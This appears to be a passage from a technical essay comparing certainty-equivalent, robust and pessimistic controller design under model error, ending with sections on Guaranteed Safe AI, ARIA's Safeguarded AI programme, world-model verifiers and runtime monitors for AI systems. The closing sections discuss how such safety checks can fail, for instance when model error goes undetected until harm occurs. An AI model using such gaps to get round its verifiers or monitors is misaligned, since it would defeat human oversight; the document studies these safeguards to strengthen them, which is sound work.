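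With noisy data this fails badly, because many different G's produce the same K. Suppose a one-state system was at x = 1 twice, with no input, and the next states were 1.2 and 0.8. The weights −2 and 3 add up to 1, as the constraint requires, and give a predicted next state of −2 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. An optimizer would pick these weights because they make the state appear to go to zero without any control. Equal weights give 1.0, the least-squares answer.

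Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021), in *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, remove this freedom with a penalty λ‖ΠG‖, where ΠG is the part of G that has no effect on K. They prove that once λ exceeds a finite threshold, ΠG is zero and the result is exactly the certainty-equivalent controller. Raising λ therefore moves the design from overfitting to certainty equivalence, and raising it past the threshold has no further effect.

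Caution comes from another penalty, ρ tr(GΣGᵀ), where Σ is the long-run covariance of the state. The unknown disturbances affect the stability condition through GΣGᵀ, so keeping this matrix small limits the damage they can do. With λ above its threshold, ρ is the one weight that moves the design away from certainty equivalence. Substituting the G with ΠG = 0 shows what it does. The design is then still certainty equivalence, but with

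ρ (W₀W₀ᵀ)⁻¹

added to the cost matrix of inputs and states, where W₀ is U₀ stacked on X₀. The penalty discourages the controller from using directions that the data cover poorly, and it fades as data accumulate.

Dörfler and colleagues compared the designs on a three-state system with the same A and B as before, using a single run of 20 steps and 100 trials per noise level. Their mixed design adds the two penalties with equal weight, and the robust design uses only the penalty on GΣGᵀ. Each table cell shows the share of trials with a stabilizing controller and the median excess cost relative to the optimum.

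| Standard deviation of the noise | Certainty equivalence | Robust penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100%, 0.003% | 100%, 0.35% | 100%, 0.35% |
| 0.1 | 100%, 0.26% | 100%, 0.74% | 100%, 0.60% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 2.4% | 100%, 3.7% | 100%, 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 97%, 14% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 12% |
| 1 | 84%, 26% | 100%, 63% | 100%, 29% |

The mixed design seems to combine the advantages of both approaches at high noise levels, but at low noise levels its unnecessary caution slightly worsens performance. These conditions were favorable, however, because the input penalty was only a thousandth of the state penalty, and Dörfler and colleagues note that this choice favors stabilizing controllers.

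The same weight can be useless on a fragile system. In the example with A = 1.05 and R = 1000, suppose the squares of the recorded states add up to 400, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.05. If the estimate is 1.01, a weight of ρ = 1 raises the state penalty only from 1 to 1.0025, which has almost no effect. The controller stabilizes the true system only if ρ is above about 230. The designer cannot learn this from the method, and the theorem of Dörfler and colleagues guarantees stability only when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the unknown system.

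They do offer a test for the finished controller. If the designer knows a bound δ on the norm of D₀, and M = GΣGᵀ, then

δ²‖M‖ + 2δ‖X₁M‖ ≤ 1 − 1/η

for some finite η guarantees stability and a cost at most η times the predicted one. It works with any noise, Gaussian or not, and restores a guarantee that the penalty alone does not give.

Regularization can also reduce robustness. Zhang, Wang and Jungers (2026), in *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control*, propose a penalty for ill-conditioned data and show that it amounts to certainty equivalence with Tikhonov-regularized identification. In its standard form, Tikhonov regularization adds μ times the sum of the squared entries of A and B to the least-squares criterion. This steadies the estimates when the data barely excite some directions, but it also shrinks them toward zero, which makes an unstable system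 look more stable than it is. In the fragile example, suppose the same 400 units of data give an unregularized estimate that is exactly right. Setting μ = 14 then lowers the estimate from 1.05 to 1.014, and the resulting controller no longer stabilizes the system.

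## When the true system is outside the model class

A fitted model can differ from the true system because of sampling error or misspecification. Sampling error comes from noise in a finite number of experiments, N, and shrinks as 1/√N. Misspecification means that no model in the class matches the true system. As data accumulate, the fit approaches the best model in the class, but the gap between that model and the true system remains.

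The results that favor certainty equivalence concern sampling error. Vignola and colleagues give their learner a model class that contains the true system. Fujinami and colleagues prove guarantees for certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomization, in each case assuming that the true system is linear in the recorded states and inputs.

### A floor under the excess cost

Let b be the parameter error that would remain with unlimited data. If b is small, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is roughly

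½bᵀHb + c/N,

where H is the cost Hessian and c depends on the experiments. Once N is well above 2c/(bᵀHb), more data barely help.

*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* illustrates this with a variant of its Doyle-type example. The input acts on the second state with strength 1, but the designer assumes a strength of 1 + ε and estimates only the input's effect on the first state. That estimate converges to the correct value, but the error in the assumed strength remains, so an excess cost of order ε²H persists however much data the designer collects. As σ falls, H grows without limit, and so does this excess cost. For σ = 0.0001, the stability limits given earlier imply that an assumed strength only 0.002% too low makes the loop unstable.

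Misspecification does little harm if b is small enough or lies in a direction that barely affects the optimal controller. But the designer doesn't know b and can't infer its size from the standard error of the fit.

The best model in the class also depends on the experiments. In the fragile one-dimensional system with A = 1.05, B = 1 and R = 1000, a designer might take A = 1.01 from an outdated specification and estimate only B. With random inputs that are independent of the state, the estimate of B converges to 1. The certainty-equivalent gain is then −0.042, which does not stabilize the true system. If the data come from u = −0.1x plus tiny test inputs, the estimate converges to about 0.6, because 1.01 − 0.1 × 0.6 equals the true closed-loop coefficient of 0.95. This model predicts well under the gain that produced the data but poorly under other gains. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory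 and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) makes the general point that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so changing the controller may introduce instability.

### Regret that keeps growing

A wrong but simple model can still be useful when data are scarce. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a learner that assumes A and B are weighted sums of a few known basis matrices and estimates only the weights. The misspecification level d is the sine of the largest angle between the space these matrices span and the true one, so it is zero when the two spaces coincide.

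Their algorithm is certainty equivalence with a fallback to a known stabilizing controller. If d is small enough, its expected regret over T steps is, up to constants, at most

with exploration noise: log²T + √T log T + √d T

without exploration noise: log²T + d²T.

The version without exploration noise requires both the initial and the optimal controller to generate data that reveal all the weights. In the other version, the variance of the exploration noise never falls below a multiple of √d, so the noise adds regret of order √d T.

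Learning all of A and B from scratch has regret of order √T. Ignoring constants, d²T overtakes √T after 1/d⁴ steps, which is 10,000 steps for d = 0.1 and 100 million for d = 0.01. With exploration noise, √d·T overtakes √T after only 1/d steps.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a linearized cart-pole system, where A and B have 20 entries in total but the physical structure leaves only five unknown weights. Without exploration noise and with d between 0.1 and 0.2, regret was at first far lower than when learning from scratch, but later became higher. Adding a sixth basis matrix made exploration noise necessary, and d = 0.05 was then enough for regret to quickly exceed that of learning from scratch. They also learned a basis from five other cart-pole systems, recorded for 1,200 steps each. This basis had a misspecification level of 0.204, and regret again started lower than when learning from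 scratch but later exceeded it. The simulations did not meet the theorems' strict conditions on d and the length of the first epoch, but the results followed the predicted trends.

Lee and colleagues suggest also estimating all of A and B from the same data, and switching to that estimate once its confidence set is smaller than a known bound on the misspecification. Switching might remove the linear term, but they leave the analysis to future work. The switch would help only if the larger model class contained the true system.

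### Unmodeled dynamics and adaptive control

Adding parameters doesn't always bring the true system into the model class. Physical systems have fast dynamics that their models leave out, such as vibrations or short delays in an actuator. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* calls hard-to-model dynamics the primary issue of robust control.

In the early 1980s, these dynamics became the center of a dispute about adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while running. Several algorithms had been proved stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (its number of poles minus its number of zeros). *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what can happen when this assumption fails.

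In their main example, the designer's model is the first-order system dy/dt = −y + 2u. In the language of transfer functions, this is 2/(s + 1). The true plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The additional factor is close to 1 for slow signals, but it weakens and delays fast ones. The controller is u = k_y z + k_r r, where z is the measured output and r is the command. The adaptation rule changes k_y at the rate −(z − y_m)z and k_r at the rate −(z − y_m)r, where y_m is the output of a reference model.

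In the first-order model, making k_y more negative only speeds up the response. The true plant becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17, and nothing in the adaptation rule keeps k_y above this limit.

The simplest failure occurs with a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 on the output. Since y_m is zero, k_y changes at the rate −z² and can only fall. The measured output settles near 3/(1 − 2k_y), which shrinks as k_y falls but never reaches zero. This drift would be harmless in the first-order model, but in the true plant the formula puts k_y at −17 after about 800 seconds. In the simulation of Rohrs and colleagues, the output looked settled for a long time before the system became unstable. They found similar drift with a constant command and a sinusoidal disturbance at every frequency they tried. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure, by a time inversely proportional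 to the square of its remaining effect on the output.

A command with a strong component at 16.1 radians per second caused instability much faster. At this frequency, the true plant responds half a cycle late, so corrections push in the wrong direction. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by a signal of the same frequency, integrates the product, and multiplies by that signal again, so its gain at this frequency keeps growing. The system became unstable while k_y and k_r were still well inside their stable range. It remained stable with a command at 8 radians per second, where the delay is shorter.

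Rohrs and colleagues reported similar results for discrete-time algorithms, including Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator, which is a certainty-equivalent design. An earlier report with the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version allows their use where a backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability.

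In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Åström blamed the instability on uninformative data. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the algorithm adjusts two. In the example, every pair with k_y + k_r = 0.5 gives the correct steady output, so disturbances can push the gains along this line until the loop is unstable. He recommended a command that varies slowly but strongly enough to determine both gains. If the designer can't choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative the data are and, when they are not informative enough, add test signals or stop adapting.

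Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative inputs can help, but warned that the system may still tolerate only extremely small modeling errors. The fast commands that destabilized their system were informative by the usual measure. To help, the information has to come from low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and outweigh the disturbances.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) derives a lower bound on the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation algorithms when the data are not informative enough and the system is perturbed. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves robustness to unmodeled dynamics for an algorithm that keeps the adapted parameters within a fixed boundary. This result covers linear plants whose states can all be measured, but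 the controller in Rohrs's example measures only the output. A boundary at k_y = −10 would have stopped the slow drift there, but a designer working from the first-order model would have no reason to choose it. Anderson counts Rohrs's counterexample among the failures of adaptive control that now have explanations and remedies.

### Robust synthesis inside the wrong class

Robust synthesis can fail for the same reason as certainty equivalence. In the earlier example, the designer wrongly fixes A at 1.01 and estimates B from random inputs. Suppose the estimate of B is exactly 1, with an interval of two standard errors on each side, and the inputs and noise have variance 1. The robust controller minimizes the worst-case cost over this interval.

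| Recorded transitions | Interval for B | K | Closed loop on the true system | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.057 | 0.993 | 309 |
| 25 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.052 | 0.998 | 994 |
| 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.046 | 1.004 | infinite |
| 400 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.044 | 1.006 | infinite |

The robust controller gets worse as data accumulate. With 16 transitions, its allowance for a weak actuator happens to compensate for the error in A. More data remove that allowance without correcting A. The robustness guarantee never applied, because every model in the uncertainty sets has A = 1.01, so none of the sets contains the true system. Domain randomization over the same intervals would have the same weakness.

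Protection requires an error bound that does not come from the fit. One source is validation data from new experiments not used for fitting. In this example, the prediction errors are close to 0.04x(t) plus noise, so regressing them on the state reveals the discrepancy of 0.04. This discrepancy is twice its standard error once the squares of the recorded states add up to 2,500. Passing such a test gives a bound only for conditions like those tested, and slow experiments, for example, reveal little about fast dynamics.

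Physical knowledge can provide a bound too. If the designer allows A to be off by 0.05 in either direction, the set runs from 0.96 to 1.06. Once B is known accurately, the robust controller for this set stabilizes the true system at a cost about 2% above the optimum, as in the earlier example with the same interval. But this allowance doesn't shrink with more data, so if the specification had been right, the extra cost of caution would remain until the designer removed the allowance.

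A bound can also cover dynamics that are missing from the model altogether. In Rohrs's plant, the relative error of the first-order model is the size of

229/(s² + 30s + 229) − 1

at each frequency. It is near zero for slow signals and peaks at about 1.16. For a fixed gain k_y = −k, the small-gain test multiplies this error by the size of 2k/(s + 1 + 2k) and requires the product to stay below 1 at every frequency. The test passes for k up to about 17, which is almost exactly the true stability limit. A designer who knew only the size of the neglected dynamics at each frequency, perhaps from tests of the actuator, could therefore have found the safe range of gains without modeling those dynamics.

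The small-gain test looked conservative earlier because it also covers errors that act with a delay. That coverage is useful against unmodeled dynamics, and a set of constant matrices A and B does not provide it.

*Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) treats the difference between a nonlinear system and its linear model as an adversarial disturbance that can grow with past states. It defines robustness as how much of this deviation the controller can tolerate before losing stability.

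### Uncertainty about the noise

The noise can also differ from what the designer assumed. In LQR, this does not change the optimal gain as long as the noise is independent and has mean zero.

The Kalman filter in LQG does depend on the noise. In the one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1, suppose a sensor measures the state, and the sensor noise and process noise both have variance 1. The filter gain is then 0.618. If the sensor noise has variance 100 instead, the best filter gain falls to 0.095, while K stays at −0.618. A designer who underestimates the sensor noise gets a filter that reacts too strongly to each measurement.

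Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, study how much performance a controller loses by guarding against a wrong noise distribution. They assume that the designer knows the system matrices exactly and has N recorded noise sequences. The robust controller minimizes the worst-case cost over all zero-mean distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the recorded data. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one distribution into the other. The set includes distributions in which noise is correlated over time. Past disturbances then help predict later ones, and the standard LQR gain may no longer be optimal.

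For linear controllers, the cost depends on the noise distribution only through its covariance. The proof therefore bounds how far the covariance can change within the distance ρ. If the set contains the true distribution, the relative excess cost is at most

2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ,

where β² is the largest eigenvalue of the recorded covariance and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the true one. For small ρ the bound grows linearly, and for larger ρ it grows quadratically. If both eigenvalues are 1, it allows an excess of 4% for ρ = 0.01 and 42% for ρ = 0.1.

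Guaranteeing that the set contains the true distribution can take an enormous amount of data. The number of samples sufficient for a small relative excess cost ε grows like 1/ε^d, where d counts every noise entry over the control horizon. With two states, one sensor and five time steps, d is more than a dozen, so halving ε multiplies the sufficient number of samples by more than 10,000.

Martin and Belgioioso simulated a system of this size with between 50 and 50,000 samples. With 50 or 100 samples, a small amount of robustness lowered the true cost, because a controller designed only for the recorded noise overfits it. With many samples, any increase in ρ raised the cost. The bound held in these simulations even with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. When N was large and ρ was above about 0.01, the bound grew at nearly the same rate as the actual excess cost.

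## Conservative learned models and safety guarantees

Some researchers hope to prove that an AI system's actions are safe before it takes them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this, because testing can find failures but can't rule them out. In their design, a mathematical world model predicts how each of the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

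Such a proof is only about the model, so the designer has to decide what to do about model error, just as in control.

### What the world model has to include

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to overapproximate these effects conservatively. An overapproximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so if nothing the model allows violates the specification, nothing the real system does will violate it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be correct without being exact. However, the model may also allow harmful behavior that never occurs in reality, and the verifier then rejects a safe action.

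The proposal distinguishes Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities and so the guarantee has to hold for every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behavior as Knightian. The model would define a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for each.

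Their definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. These options resemble certainty equivalence, robust synthesis and domain randomization. (The comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect, because a verifier checks a finished system while those methods design a controller.)

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Exact Bayesian inference over world models would solve this in theory but is usually intractable, so they suggest approximating it with large neural networks or sampling methods. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

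### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. But according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest.

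Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years, starting from data that nobody has.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposals include much narrower checks, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. Martinez Suñe disputes Dickson's claim that advocates expect a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. On the missing data, Ammann replies that a model used only to keep a variable within bounds doesn't need complete initial conditions.

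These replies answer the demand for exactness, but someone still has to show that the bounds are wide enough. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because its users now have to show that the world model matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because an AI system could predict the world well without anyone being able to turn its knowledge into a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

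The bounds can also be too wide. A comment under Ammann's reply calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be narrow enough to prove anything useful. Another asks how one would overapproximate human psychology. If the set of possible human reactions includes being talked into almost anything, the verifier may have to reject every conversation. Robust synthesis has the same problem when its uncertainty set is so wide that no single controller works for all of it.

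Ammann's other safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs. If observations deviate from the model's predictions, a more cautious backup controller takes over. Her example is a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the paddle's soft rubber with three extra springs. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when it stops matching the data.

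The critic who used the word "risible" supports monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes the guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is. However, monitoring doesn't help when the first visible sign of a model error is the harm itself.

### ARIA's programme and the state of the work in 2026

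The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such a "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped its machine-learning track because AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the capabilities the track was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and verification.

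ARIA then canceled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The theoretical aim is still a conservative world model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded teams describes the goal as a mathematical language that can "soundly over approximate" many application domains. Ammann's thesis calls for this language to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

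The thesis also relies on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check, so that AI can search for them and a small trusted program can check them. An example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks along every path of a system and so proves the system is stable. For a known linear system without noise, one Lyapunov function is xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation.

The thesis cites an earlier US military research programme as evidence that verification can work. In that programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Software is a favorable case because its designers can read the exact rules it follows. ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent, but this choice means the first demonstrations will provide little evidence about learned models of physical or social systems. Ammann lists energy grids,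 medical devices and supply chains as later targets. For scientific models with uncertain causes, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency, a weaker goal than correctness.

### A low average cost is not a safety guarantee

The LQR results rank controllers by average quadratic cost, which can be low even if the state occasionally exceeds a hard safety limit.

In the one-dimensional example with A = B = Q = R = 1, the designer knows B, estimates A as 0.9 and can't rule out any value from 0.7 to 1.1. If no disturbance is larger than 1 and the closed loop keeps a fraction a of each deviation, a state that starts at zero never exceeds 1/(1 − |a|) in size.

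| Design | K | Average cost on the true system | Largest deviation on the true system | Largest deviation for any A in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.538 | 1.64σ² | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Lowest worst-case average cost | −0.703 | 1.64σ² | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| Smallest worst-case deviation | −0.900 | 1.83σ² | 1.11 | 1.25 |

The first two controllers have the same average cost on the true system, but certainty equivalence allows 31% larger deviations. If the machine breaks at a deviation of 1.5, the certainty-equivalent controller can break it. The second controller can't, but the designer has no way to prove that, because the controller would be unsafe if A were 1.1. Only the third design is provably safe, and its average cost is 13% above the optimum.

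A guarantee that holds for every plausible model suits a hard limit, but it must apply to the quantity being limited. The constrained version of the method from 2018 includes limits on states and inputs, which robust synthesis for average cost lacks.

If the noise is Gaussian, no limit holds forever, so the specification has to cap the probability of harm instead. The confidence level of the uncertainty set then matters a great deal, because a set that excludes the true system 5% of the time can't by itself support a claim that the probability of harm is one in a million.

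With 18 unknown parameters, as in the three-state test system, the confidence ellipsoid of Fujinami and colleagues needs to be only 22% wider to lower the chance of missing the true parameters from 5% to one in a million. But this calculation assumes that the system is linear and the noise Gaussian. To rely on the result, the designer would have to be almost as certain of those assumptions as of the safety claim.

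### Pessimism when the data are fixed

The closest evidence from outside linear control comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed dataset without collecting new data. A greedy algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated value, much as certainty equivalence does. A pessimistic algorithm lowers each estimate according to its uncertainty before choosing.

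Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain that a greedy algorithm tends to choose actions that look good by luck because they have had few trials. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.5 and 100 trials, ten others have a true average reward of zero and one trial each, and the noise has variance 1. The greedy algorithm then picks one of the ten about 97% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces this to about 10%.

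For decisions over many steps, one conservative algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step, it subtracts a bound on the estimation error from each action's estimated value, then picks the action with the highest result. If the error bounds are correct, the expected loss compared with the optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) is at most twice the total of these bounds along the path the optimal policy takes. Poor data about other actions does not raise this limit. When the dataset covers the optimal path well, the loss shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs.

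The general advantage of pessimism is that an algorithm can compete with any single policy that the data cover well, whereas guarantees without pessimism require good data on every policy (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025). The drawback is that a pessimistic algorithm avoids poorly covered actions even when they are better (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

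The same proof also gives a lower bound on the chosen policy's expected reward. This bound is a kind of certificate, but it concerns an average, so it protects against rare harm only if the reward function penalizes that harm heavily enough.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that pessimism has no advantage under a simple worst-case criterion. They consider a choice among k actions, where action i has nᵢ recorded trials, and rules that pick the highest value of

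average recorded reward + α/√nᵢ.

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. For a wide range of α, all three have a worst-case loss within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In the worst case, the best action can have the fewest trials, and then no rule can do well. There is also a proof that no rule is best in every situation, because any rule that is optimal in one does arbitrarily worse than the best rule in some other.

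The rules still differ from case to case. Pessimism works well if at least one good action has many trials. Optimism needs many trials of every action worse than some good one, which is a stricter condition. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have many trials, pessimism has the better performance bound in at least 99.6% of cases. Xiao and colleagues also justify pessimism with a criterion that sets a lower standard for an algorithm when the value of the best action is hard to predict.

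*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that no fixed policy does better than the greedy rule, which chooses the action with the highest expected reward, when performance is averaged over everything that could be true given the data. The proof uses the correct posterior distribution for this average, which a designer rarely knows.

Even two worst-case criteria can disagree, as noted in the 2025 survey. Suppose one action has an average reward between 0.4 and 0.5, and another has an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9. The first has the higher guaranteed reward, but the second has the smaller worst-case regret, 0.2 against 0.5. If any reward below 0.35 means harm, only the first action is certifiably safe. The robust design of Fujinami and colleagues is a poor fit for a fixed safety limit because it minimizes worst-case excess cost, a form of regret.

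Recent experiments also suggest that offline learning does not always need pessimism. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train a policy to maximize average reward across a collection of learned world models. Unlike a fixed LQR controller, the policy can adapt as it observes the real system. On 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new best results on seven. It typically simulated 64 to 512 steps ahead in the learned models, but stopped a run when the models' uncertainty became too high.

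A simpler test shows where the advantage comes from. Two actions are available, but the dataset contains trials of only the first, which succeeds half the time. A strongly pessimistic algorithm always chooses the first action. The method of Ni and colleagues briefly tries the second and keeps whichever works better. It does much better than the pessimistic algorithm if the second action is good and slightly worse if it is bad.

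The form of the pessimism can matter more than its strength, and the shape of the uncertainty set matters in LQR too. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested it at other angles. When the learned values were equally pessimistic in all four positions, performance stayed close to optimal even with errors ten times the maximum reward. When the pessimism differed between positions, performance worsened as the pessimism increased.

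### Which linear results carry over

The comparison with LQR is mostly an inference, and it is strongest for smooth problems with good data. Fujinami and colleagues cite work that extends the efficiency results for certainty equivalence to smooth nonlinear systems. The advantage of certainty equivalence with plentiful data therefore isn't limited to linear models.

Nonlinear systems can require data with broader coverage than linear ones. In a linear system, A and B are the same everywhere, so experiments near zero can be used to predict behavior far from it. A nonlinear system can behave differently in states the experiments never reached, so a million recorded steps of normal operation may provide almost no information about an emergency. This is why the theorem of Jin and colleagues depends on which states and actions the data cover, not just on how much data there is.

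The quadratic rule for excess cost also holds only when the optimum is smooth. When a designer chooses between two actions, a small estimation error can reverse the choice, and the loss can be as large as the combined error in the two estimates. The best possible worst-case loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried action. In LQR, by contrast, the 1/√N bound for robust synthesis probably resulted from a weakness in the proof.

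Hard limits also remove the smooth optimum. Suppose an action of size u has an effect bu that must not exceed 1, larger actions are more useful, and the designer has an unbiased, normally distributed estimate b̂ of b. Certainty equivalence chooses u = 1/b̂, so the effect exceeds the limit whenever b̂ < b, which happens half the time however much data there is. Adding two standard errors to b̂ reduces this to 2.3%. The action is then smaller by about two standard errors as a fraction of b, and this reduction shrinks as 1/√N with the number of samples N. Near such a limit, caution sacrifices more performance than it does in LQR with plentiful data, but it also makes violations rarer, which more data alone can't do.

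LQR also assumes that the system's dynamics stay the same whatever the controller does. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations without precedent, and they advise designers to assume that the data will change. They mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them, which would invalidate earlier safety tests. Pessimism about rarely tried actions doesn't solve this, because a common action can also have new effects once people respond to it. The theorem of Jin and colleagues assumes that the data come from the same environment in which the policy will operate. Including many possible human responses in the world model would help only if they include the ones that actually occur.

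The last difference is whether the system can recover. A stable linear system recovers from any deviation, and a single bad episode barely affects the average cost. The method of Ni and colleagues also depends on recovery, because it learns by trying the unknown action. If each trial has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of causing it within ten trials is almost 10%.

Ammann's reply to critics describes a design for systems that can recover, in which a verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety after the next few steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The proof then has to cover only a short time, which limits how much the model's errors can accumulate. Adaptive LQR algorithms do something similar when they return to a controller already known to be stabilizing. But no backup can undo actions such as publishing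 dangerous information. For those, the model has to predict the consequences correctly before the AI system acts.
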